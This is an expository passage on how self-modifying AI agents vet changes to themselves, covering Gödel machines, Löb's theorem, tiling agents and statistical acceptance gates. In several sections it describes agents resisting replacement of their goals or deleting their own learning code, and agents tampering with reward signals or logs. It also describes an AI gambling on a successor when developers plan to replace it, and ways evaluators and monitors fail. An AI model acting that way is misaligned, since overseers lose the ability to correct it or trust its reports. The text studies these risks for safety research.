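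Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions "under some usual assumptions". Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard proved only that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. Such a policy also exists for ignorant agents, which may modify themselves anyway. Their 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

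### What it leaves out

The third assumption removes most of the problem of vetting. If an agent already knew that the database-query module would damage its bug fixing, it would hardly need a gate. A realistic agent with a wrong forecast would install the module, believing it would help. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next to relax, so that an agent has to learn what its changes do. More computing power would not fully solve the vetting problem, because logic limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning about a successor.

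The original utility function may also be wrong, in which case the theorem implies that a realistic agent will preserve the error. If designers find the error and try to replace the function, the agent will resist and may even turn off its own learning. Suppose an assistant scores its answers by how short they are, and its designers plan to replace that score next month with one learned from users. The new score will lead to longer answers, which the current score rates as worse, so the assistant would count deleting the learning code as an improvement. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar worry about exploration. An agent may need to try actions that look unpromising to find out that its picture of the world is wrong, but these experiments lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the code that makes it try them.

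An agent can also keep its utility function unchanged but corrupt the information that reaches it. The chess agent, for example, could alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the coding agent that removed the markers from its logs did much the same thing.

Goal preservation protects sound goals from a component that would corrupt them, but it also makes unsound goals harder to correct. This is a problem because nobody has written down a utility function good enough to need no correction.

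### Changes that make later correction harder

An agent can also become harder to correct without any change to its goals. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a *utility–learning tension*, in which a change raises the utility an agent measures today but weakens the conditions the agent needs to learn from later data.

The analysis uses statistical learning theory, in which a learner sees some examples, then picks a predictor from a family, such as all straight lines. The family is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to very probably pick a predictor nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process produced the data. This depends on how rich the family is, as measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its predictors can label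 in every possible way. A family is learnable only if that number is finite.

For example, a learner might sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 points, so with 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match every label even if the labels came from coin tosses. Its perfect score is no evidence that it will get the next example right. If the learner raises the degree by one whenever that improves its score, each step looks like an improvement, but the learner ends up with a family of polynomials so flexible that its data can't show which ones will predict well.

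According to the main theorem, the set of all predictors in the families that a self-modifying agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes is PAC learnable if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite. Checking each family separately isn't enough, because an agent that moves freely among families can fit anything, even if each family contains a single predictor and so has a VC dimension of 0.

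Wang and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a required gain τ plus a margin for error in both scores. It must also belong to a family of predictors whose capacity was capped before anyone looked at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the agent's error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

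The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for any data, and Wang and colleagues concede that large neural networks often do far better than such guarantees suggest. Their proof that self-modification destroys learnability assumes a utility function that rewards extra capacity. They also assume that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent at work. I therefore read the theorem as a warning about how much a string of good validation scores can establish.

 

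Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent *teachable* if, after any series of changes that its gate permits, it can still take in corrections, new constraints and revised goals from people. An agent that has lost this ability is *structurally incorrigible*, even if it has no wish to resist. Their simplest example is a learner with two channels, one for task reward and one for human correction. If the learner's changes to itself gradually shrink the weight on correction, it keeps improving at its task and its update procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less.

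The earlier theorem covers only part of this danger. PAC learning compares a learner with the best predictor *in its own family*, so an agent that cut its family down to a single fixed rule would satisfy the theorem even though nobody could teach it anything. A cap on capacity therefore also needs a lower limit, and the 2026 paper proposes one in which a gate should reject any change that pushes the agent's response to correction below a set threshold.

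The evidence that this happens is thin so far. In a small synthetic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one classifier within a fixed budget of updates and let another continue past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both classifiers the same bounded correction and measured the improvement on related held-out cases. The first gained 0.50 percentage points and the second gained 0.44, about 12% less, but the spread around each figure was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Neither classifier modified itself. The experiment shows at most that extra training can make a model slightly less responsive to correction.

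The proposed test is still good because it measures how much a component improves after correction, which an ordinary gate misses. A developer could give the current component and the candidate the same batch of corrections, then compare how much each improves on similar cases outside the batch. Suppose the current component goes from 60% to 75% and the candidate from 62% to 64%. A gate that compared only the scores before correction would choose the candidate.

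### Stable goals or slowly changing ones

Some researchers doubt that a self-modifying system should keep its goals fixed. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) considers systems that keep their top-level goals while modifying themselves (*goal stability*) and systems whose goals may change, but only at a modest pace (*moderated goal evolution*). Either kind of system would have a *metagoal*, a goal about how to manage its other goals.

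For goal stability, the metagoal asks that each change in goals be smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is an interval of time, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 10 and c is 0.8, the next is smaller than 8 and the one after that smaller than 6.4. The changes add up to less than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50. The goals settle, but they could end up far from where they started. Goertzel also expects random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly in practice.

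Moderated evolution gives a weaker assurance because it limits how fast goals change but not how far, so many small changes in one direction can add up to a large one. Its advantage is that a system can move away from mistaken goals. Goertzel suggests a mixture, in which a system lets its goals evolve when this seems manageable and holds them steady when too much is uncertain. In his most flexible version, even the measure of distance between goals may gradually change. That seems risky, because a system could then make a large change count as a small one.

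Goertzel rejects the alternative of making part of the system unchangeable. He expects a highly adaptable system to find ways around its fixed parts, or to persuade, bribe or negotiate with someone who can change them. He also doubts that AI systems can reliably guard one another unless the guards have suitable motives themselves. These objections are serious for the systems he has in mind, which are at or above the human level. They are less persuasive for a present-day coding agent, because a developer can block its access to a scoring program with ordinary file permissions. His own proposal is only semi-formal, as he acknowledges, and it still needs a way to keep the metagoal working while the rest of the system changes.

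### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI unable to verify its successor's goals has a reason not to improve itself. This follows from Omohundro's argument. If a more capable successor might pursue different goals, building it could be a serious mistake by the AI's present goals. People have the same reason to hesitate before building AI systems more capable than themselves.

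A simple calculation shows how strong the reason is. Let S be the value that the AI expects if it stays as it is, W the value if it improves and its successor keeps its goals, and L the value if the successor has different goals. With a probability *p* that the goals survive, improving is worthwhile when

*p* > (S − L) ÷ (W − L)

| Situation | S | W | L | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
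| Large improvement | 6 | 9 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Small improvement | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 91% |
| Large improvement, poor prospects otherwise | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12.5% |

An AI that is doing well should be reluctant to risk its goals for a small gain. But an AI with poor prospects might gamble on a successor that it hardly trusts. It can end up in that position if rival systems are improving or its developers are about to replace it, because staying the same then does little to preserve its goals.

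The risk also depends on the type of change. An AI that adds a search tool it can later remove risks much less than one that retrains all its weights. An AI could also reduce the danger of each change by improving in small steps and keeping the old version running to check the new one, though small errors may add up.

The argument applies only to agents that reason realistically about their future. The hedonistic agent in the chess example would gladly change its goals, and the ignorant one wouldn't notice the danger. Many current agents edit themselves because a developer programmed them to, and they have no settled view of their own long-term interests. Developers also make many of the decisions about new models, and an AI's reluctance wouldn't necessarily stop them.

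Salib's argument gives some reason to expect capable, goal-directed systems to be cautious about large, irreversible changes. It is much less reassuring about AI progress in general, because even a cautious AI may be overconfident about its successor, and any advance in verifying goals would remove its reason to hold back.

### When a change reaches the judge

So far, the goals or the scoring measure have stayed fixed while other parts changed. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) distinguishes the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria by which it judges the changes. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system that revises its own criteria. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites a lot of its code, but people outside the system set the standard for success.

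Koch calls the central difficulty the *evaluative lock*. Judging a new criterion by an old one can show only that the new one looks acceptable by the old standard. Judging it by some other criterion requires someone to justify that criterion.

Suppose the coding agent's gate has two requirements: the average score may not fall by more than 0.03, and the score on any single kind of task may not fall by more than 0.05. This gate rejects the database-query module because the bug-fixing score drops by 0.12. Someone then proposes checking only the average to save computing time. This change leaves the agent's scores the same that day, so the old gate approves it. The next day, the new gate accepts the query module because the average falls by only 0.003.

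The old gate correctly compared how well two agents do their tasks, but it didn't measure how the proposed change affected which *later* changes the agent would accept. Repetition makes this worse. If a gate compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor and allows a drop of 0.03, ten accepted changes could lower the average by 0.30.

A better test would run both gates on past changes whose effects are already known, and count how many harmful changes each gate accepts and how many useful ones it rejects. Someone outside the gates still has to decide which past changes were harmful. This doesn't escape Koch's lock, but it lets people examine the standard.

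Wang and colleagues face the same problem, because the guarantee from their two conditions holds only if the agent can't weaken the gate. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that provably keep the same limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of who oversees the overseer.

A change can also make a judge unreliable without altering its code. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own practice, Luo, Bai and colleagues describe how safety monitors depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. For example, a robot's controller may send speed commands on a scale from 0 to 1, and a monitor may block anything above 0.5. If 1 means 10 centimetres per second, the monitor limits the robot to 5 centimetres per second. If an update rescales the commands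 so that 1 means 20 centimetres per second, the unchanged monitor lets the robot move at 10, and the test that once showed the monitor was safe no longer applies.

A judge's mistakes can also spread through what a system learns. Luo and colleagues report a simulated experiment in which a robot-learning agent wrote and saved its own program for recognising success. The program marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of those had failed. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. One run with the program isn't enough to show that it caused the whole difference.

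### What a protected evaluator must contain

Putting the scoring code in a locked file is a start, but a protected evaluator needs more than that:

- **Evidence that the candidate cannot write.** This might come from held-out trials, write-protected measurements, separate instruments or human review. It also has to be able to reveal the failure in question. A camera that can't see the underside of an object won't detect damage there, however well someone protects the recording.
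- **The whole decision procedure.** The tests, the scorer, the acceptance rule and its thresholds all belong inside the boundary. The developer should set the thresholds before seeing the results, or use fresh data after adjusting them.
- **A record of what each check assumes.** The record should list the versions of the components with which someone validated the check. If one of them changes, the evaluator should treat the check as out of date until someone repeats it.
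- **Control over release.** The program that proposes changes should have only the permissions it needs for the current experiment. A separate service should hold the emergency stop and the authority to put a new version into use.

Some robot systems already protect parts of their evaluation from the software that makes changes. In ENPIRE, coding agents can modify a robot's training software but not the services that reset the robot and verify its success. RegenHarness requires a change to preserve its safety rules, pass regression checks, improve a measure chosen in advance and receive authorisation for release, and the updater cannot weaken these requirements. For its deployment on a real four-legged robot, RegenHarness documents how the system ran but does not measure whether revisions improved it.

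It is also sensible to keep an old version to return to, provided it includes all the parts that have to work together, because an old grasping policy may fail with a new memory format. Restoring software won't repair an object the robot crushed during testing, so some limits have to apply during the test, before the gate's decision.

A protected evaluator will eventually need to change. One that learned to recognise a clumsy robot's failures may miss the subtler failures of a better robot. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the evaluator fixed during each update, then testing it against current outcomes, revising it if necessary, and relabelling the stored data to match. Those outcomes must come from a source other than the evaluator and the candidate. In one robot system, PlayWorld, long training inside a learned simulation kept raising the simulation's predicted reward while the success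 rate on the physical robot fell, a difference that only trials on the real robot could reveal.

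## Proving that a change helps

A proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow, including ones nobody thought to test, while a trial on a real robot tests only the situations that come up. This matters most for a system that rewrites itself, because one bad rewrite may damage the judgement it uses to make all later ones.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes in detail how a system could accept changes to itself based only on proof that they help. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

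### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a program, *p*, that has two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite either part, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

To prove things about itself, the machine needs axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. They cover:

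- **The hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
- **The starting software:** the full text of *p*. This isn't circular, because a program can contain the means to print its own code.
- **The environment:** whatever the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. This may be a set of possible probability distributions instead of a definite prediction.
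- **Reward and utility:** which inputs count as reward, what computation and physical actions cost, and how to add these up. The usual utility, *u*, is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.
- **Mathematics:** the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that each build a proof line by line. These programs can add a line only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot add an invalid step. One instruction records part of the machine's current memory as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed. Another writes a proposed rewrite, called *switchprog*.

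The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*:

u(state at time t₁, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁, with switchbit = 0)

While the switchbit is 0, the machine carries on with *p* and keeps searching. Once it has the proof, it sets the bit to 1 and runs switchprog at time t₁, which is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time.

### Why the comparison includes side effects

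The target theorem compares the utility of two whole futures, so a component's score on its own task matters only through its effect on that utility. In the coding agent from the first section, keeping the database-query module always active slightly lowered the average score, so the target theorem is false for that rewrite and can't be proved from true axioms. The rewrite that loads the module only for queries raised the average from 0.70 to 0.75, so a proof might exist for it.

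The theorem also accounts for what the machine loses by not waiting. Suppose the agent has 1,000 tasks left. A different module would raise its average to 0.72 immediately, and further searching would find the better rewrite, which averages 0.75, after 100 tasks.

| Choice | First 100 tasks | Other 900 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better rewrite | 70 | 675 | 745 |
| Install the module, which leaves no room for the better rewrite | 72 | 648 | 720 |
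| Install the module, which leaves room for the better rewrite | 72 | 675 | 747 |

An ordinary gate would accept the module in both cases, because it beats the current one. A Gödel machine that could prove these figures would accept the module only if doing so did not rule out the better rewrite.

Eurisko's H59 would gain nothing in such a machine by putting its name on other rules' discoveries, since the machine doesn't use ratings of individual rules to decide whether to make a change. But the machine still depends on its measure of reward. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms says that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory both equal 1, on the assumption that only outside inputs can change those bits. If a rewrite could set the bits itself, either that assumption would be false or the machine could correctly prove that it should spend the rest of its lifetime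 setting them. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy in an environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. This is because waiting includes every alternative the search might find later, so proving that a rewrite is better than waiting also proves that it is better than holding out for any of them.

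The result depends on the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the proof searcher that the machine started with. A much better rewrite may exist that this searcher would never find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

A consistent theory never proves a contradiction, but it can prove false statements. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example that starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The enlarged theory proves this false statement but is still consistent, because Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine with a consistent but mistaken description of its hardware could likewise prove that a damaging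 rewrite is useful, so its axioms have to be true for its rewrites to actually be optimal.

### Practical limits

True axioms about the world are hard to supply. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is part of its environment, so its models of the environment have to fit inside that environment. Real hardware also makes errors. Schmidhuber suggests a version of the machine whose theorems are only probably true, which he thinks may be the most realistic approach.

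Nobody knows how to prove that a new paragraph of instructions will help an agent built on a language model fix more bugs, even though a designer could write exact axioms for the model's billions of weights and for the arithmetic that uses them to produce text. The proof would also need assumptions about which bugs users will bring.

Search time is another obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving shorter programs more. If a program has probability P under this scheme and needs *f* steps to write the proof, the whole search takes on the order of *f*/P steps. For a program made of 40 binary choices, P is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the search could take about a trillion times as long as running the program itself. The machine may later speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first proof without that help.

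By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent axiom system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass up some useful rewrites because it could not prove that they help. People often adopt useful changes on the evidence of trials, so Schmidhuber seems wrong to reply that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. A Gödel machine could use trial results as premises, but its axioms would first have to state what those results imply about future tasks, and statistical tests address that question more directly.

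Some proofs should be much easier, because the machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, it is probably worthwhile whatever the exact figures are. Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now without first working out the best route. Even so, nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

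### Löb's theorem

Logic also sets a limit that faster computers would not remove. Schmidhuber says that a proof of a target theorem also covers all later self-modifications the rewrite leads to. But the rewritten machine will make those changes because it has found proofs. To evaluate them in advance, the present machine has to establish whether the statements its successor proves will be true.

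This looks easy if both machines use the same axioms. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it isn't. Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic, and let Prov(A) be the statement that A has a proof in T. Then:

If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

In words, the principle "if A has a proof, then A is true" is provable in T only for statements that T can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

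1. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A but does not prove A.
2. Then adding "A is false" to T produces no contradiction, so the enlarged theory, T*, is consistent.
3. In T*, A is false. Since Prov(A) would make A true, T* proves that A has no proof in T.
4. By the reasoning of step 2, which T* can reproduce, this means that T* is consistent. So T* proves its own consistency.
5. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so T must have proved A after all.

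Suppose an agent has a goal, G, and takes an action *b* only when it has proved in T that *b* leads to G. It is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but is much better at finding proofs.

The agent can't work out in advance what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The *Vingean principle* is that such reasoning has to be abstract, because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to argue from the successor's rule:

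1. The agent needs a proof in T that switching on the successor leads to G.
2. It knows that the successor will do *b* only after finding a proof in T that *b* leads to G. So it can prove that if the successor does *b*, then Prov(*b* → G).
3. It needs *b* → G itself. So for every action *b* that the successor might take, it needs Prov(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it already proves *b* → G.
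5. The agent would therefore have to show beforehand that *every* action open to the successor leads to G. That is normally impossible, because some of those actions are harmful.

For example, the successor could delete a customer database. The agent has no proof that deleting it leads to G, and has strong reason to expect that its successor won't find one. But the agent can't prove in T that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving that T is consistent.

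The obstacle applies even to an exact copy of the agent, or to the same agent tomorrow, so it doesn't depend on the successor being faulty or dishonest. It also limits what a Gödel machine can prove. The machine might still justify switching to a faster subroutine that provably gives the same outputs, but it would struggle to justify a rewrite whose benefits depend on the truth of theorems it hasn't yet proved.

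### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be the basic theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉, because the step it needs, from "T₉ proves that *b* leads to G" to "*b* leads to G", is an axiom of T₁₀. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since no theory has axioms stating that whatever it proves itself is true.

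However, each generation uses up a level. After ten changes, the successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve another like itself. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. An agent that changed itself once an hour would need 8,760 levels to last a year. The later agents are also logically weaker, although self-improvement was meant to make them more capable.

The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* argues that a sensible sequence of agents should be able to continue indefinitely. It builds a small model in which every agent shares one formal system, so the sequence doesn't run out of levels. The model's first result is a failure of self-trust.

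### Trust that can go on for ever

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the goal of this research *tiling*. A tiling agent approves the construction of successors that share much of its design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to Weaver, they found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he suspects is unavoidable. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can also tile in environments, such as causal graphs with a particular structure, about which they can prove some convenient properties.

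Weaver starts with a simpler case, in which an agent builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and only looks for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent knows how the assistant works, but by Löb's theorem it can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

To avoid this, Weaver adds a new symbol, □A, which means that A is *assertible*, that is, someone could have a perfect justification for asserting it. His system includes the rule A → □A but not the reverse, □A → A. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which is a limited form of self-trust. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is true, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement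 and never proves that one is assertible.

He then changes the rule for acting so that □A permits any action that A would permit. The assistant's report gives the agent □A, so the agent can act without checking the proof, even though it still hasn't proved A. In effect, the designer has put the trust into the rule for acting instead of the logic. That is reasonable for an agent whose purpose is to act, but the designer now has to be right that the theory deserves this trust.

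Letting a successor *act* is harder, because the first agent has to approve every judgement the successor might make. In Weaver's solution, the first agent may act if it can prove that the action leads to □□…□G, with κ₁ boxes. The second agent needs κ₂ boxes, the third κ₃, and each number is one less than the last. Each agent's standard is therefore slightly stricter than its predecessor's, so each can approve the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease for ever, but any finite set of these conditions is consistent, so the whole infinite list is consistent by the compactness theorem. Weaver suggests treating κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

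He also offers a much simpler solution, which is to let the new agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

Another reply, from the online essay *escaping the loebian obstacle*, is that an agent which acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this. It should therefore also trust any other agent's proof in that logic. This works well for the assistant, but less well for a successor that makes its own decisions. The successor acts on the logic plus a belief that the logic is sound, and the first agent's belief covers only the logic. If the first agent extends its belief to cover the combination, its successor can do the same, and the first agent's belief again covers less than the successor acts on.

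### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that, in one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent's reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a security hole but has no deadline. Each version of the agent can fix the hole or leave it to the next version.

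1. Version 1 considers handing the job on. It knows that version 2 will act only on a proof that its action leads to someone fixing the hole.
2. Version 1 trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will fix the hole whatever version 2 does.
3. Handing the job on therefore achieves the goal, and version 1 does so.
4. Version 2 reasons the same way about version 3, and so on. The hole stays open.

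Every version relies on the next one's proof, and no proof depends on an actual repair. A finite chain of theories prevents this because the last version has no successor it can trust, so it must fix the hole itself. An endless chain has no last version, so it lacks this protection. Weaver's repeated boxes seem open to the same failure, because his argument only requires each agent to do *something* when switched on, and switching on the next agent would count.

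A deadline solves the problem, and so does valuing early repairs more. If fixing the hole is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after, an agent that compares these values will fix it at once. But the designer has to put that urgency into the goal, because an agent that checks only whether someone will eventually fix the hole can still keep putting off the repair.

By the time of a MIRI workshop on these questions, researchers had solutions for both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of the workshop, calls them "by no means satisfactory." The solutions worked on the known test problems, which made it harder to say what was wrong with them.

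### From proof to probability

Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. But in the abstract of their paper, printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they call proofs the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor. The usual theory of expected utility did not reflect the Vingean principle that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because it cannot predict the successor's actions in detail.

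More recent work tries to fix expected utility instead. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first such results for several versions of *updateless decision theory* (UDT). In each situation, a UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

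In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks, it never gains by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at once and so has no later self to trust.

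An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can leave the agent stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red, because a mixture earns nothing. Similarly, a gate that tests one change at a time can reject both a new memory format and the code that reads it, because neither helps without the other. The tiling proofs for UDT 1.0 have to assume that such situations don't occur.

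According to the most realistic of these theorems, a UDT 1.0 agent will not strictly prefer to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule it will use to make later decisions, not the decisions themselves. This limit on the agent's knowledge respects the Vingean principle, but the other assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and it may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

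*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes on their paper, relaxes that last assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone, so the error doesn't grow. Lasting trust would still require the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for all the modifications it might consider.

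Real agents are also unsure about facts they could work out with enough computing time. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It requires that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit those probabilities. An agent could use it to hold a reasonable degree of belief in a successor's conclusions. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for UDT because UDT relies on what the agent would have wanted before it learned anything. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about how to combine the two, but expect even a successful result to be "woefully unrealistic".

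These theorems also address a different question from most vetting. They are meant to show that an agent has no reason to remove a safeguard or change how it makes decisions, but such an agent would still have to find out whether a new database module helps.

### Proving small components correct

Most new components have a narrower job than a successor does. For a sorting routine or a file-access layer, people can often write down exactly what the code should do. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to proving that the code meets this specification, because the proof concerns what the code does, not whether everything it might later prove is true.

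The specification has to be written carefully. If it only requires a sorting routine to return items in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every possible program. But many programs have manageable proofs, especially those written with proof in mind. Language models have made this more practical, since a model can write both the code and the proof, and a small, fixed program can check them. People using the code don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, so the same method can work for code from strangers.

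A system could even replace its proof checker if it can prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept. This is an ordinary fact about two programs, and proving it doesn't require proving that every accepted proof reaches a true conclusion. A faster checker could pass this test, but one that used stronger axioms would fail it.

What a component proof can establish about the whole system depends on the claim. For the query module, it might look like this:

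| Claim | Can a proof about the module settle it? |
|---|---|
| Every query it writes is valid | Yes, for a precise definition of "valid" |
| The agent never changes the database | Only if all access to the database goes through the module |
| Bug fixing gets no worse | Only if the module provably has no effect on that work |
| The agent does better on next month's tasks | No |

The second claim shows how proofs about parts can combine into a proof about the whole system. If one component controls all access to the database and provably allows only reading, the agent can't change the database, whatever its language model does. Such guarantees are valuable because they hold even when nobody can predict the model's behavior.

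Proofs still depend on the connections between parts. In the robot example from the previous section, a proof that the safety monitor blocks every command above 0.5 would stay valid after the update to the speed scale. But it would no longer guarantee a safe speed, because it doesn't cover how 0.5 converts to centimetres per second.

Bug fixing is harder to protect. If the module is a separate program that runs only for queries, a proof of isolation may be enough. But if it adds instructions that the language model reads during every task, those instructions could affect how the model fixes bugs, and nobody has a specification for how the model will respond to them. The module could write perfect queries and still make the agent worse at fixing bugs. Checking for this requires running the whole agent on bugs.

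## Statistical tests for accepting a change

An agent's score on a set of tasks varies from run to run, even when the agent hasn't changed. Most gates don't account for this variation and accept a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. Researchers call such a gate *greedy*.

### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose a coding agent has 40 test tasks, and someone proposes an edit that makes no real difference. The two versions will still get different results on some tasks, say 10, because a language model's output is partly random. Each of those 10 is equally likely to favour either version, so the edited version comes out ahead about 38% of the time. If the agent tries 20 edits like this, with new tasks each time, a greedy gate, which accepts any edit that scores higher, will accept seven or eight of them on average.

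Most systems reuse the same tasks to test each change. The proposer sees which of the 40 tasks failed and writes its next edit to fix them, so the edits gradually fit those tasks better than the work they represent. A larger test set helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many tasks, and the number of attempts keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a greedy agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones look significant. In the experiments, small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters revised their own instructions, mainly for school mathematics problems. The gate that accepted or rejected each change used the same 40 tasks every round, and ZayxShawn checked each decision on 120 others. When no real improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these,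 72% to 100% failed to improve the agent, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

### Acceptance as a bet

ZayxShawn's alternative gate, PACE, runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores any task where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a score of 1 and bets half its current score on the candidate in each remaining task. PACE multiplies the score by 1.5 if only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 if only the other version does. It accepts the candidate if the score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss.

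If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1 unit and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The gate can therefore check the total after every task and stop as soon as it has enough evidence. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*. An ordinary significance test would give too many false positives if someone checked it repeatedly and stopped as soon as the result was significant.

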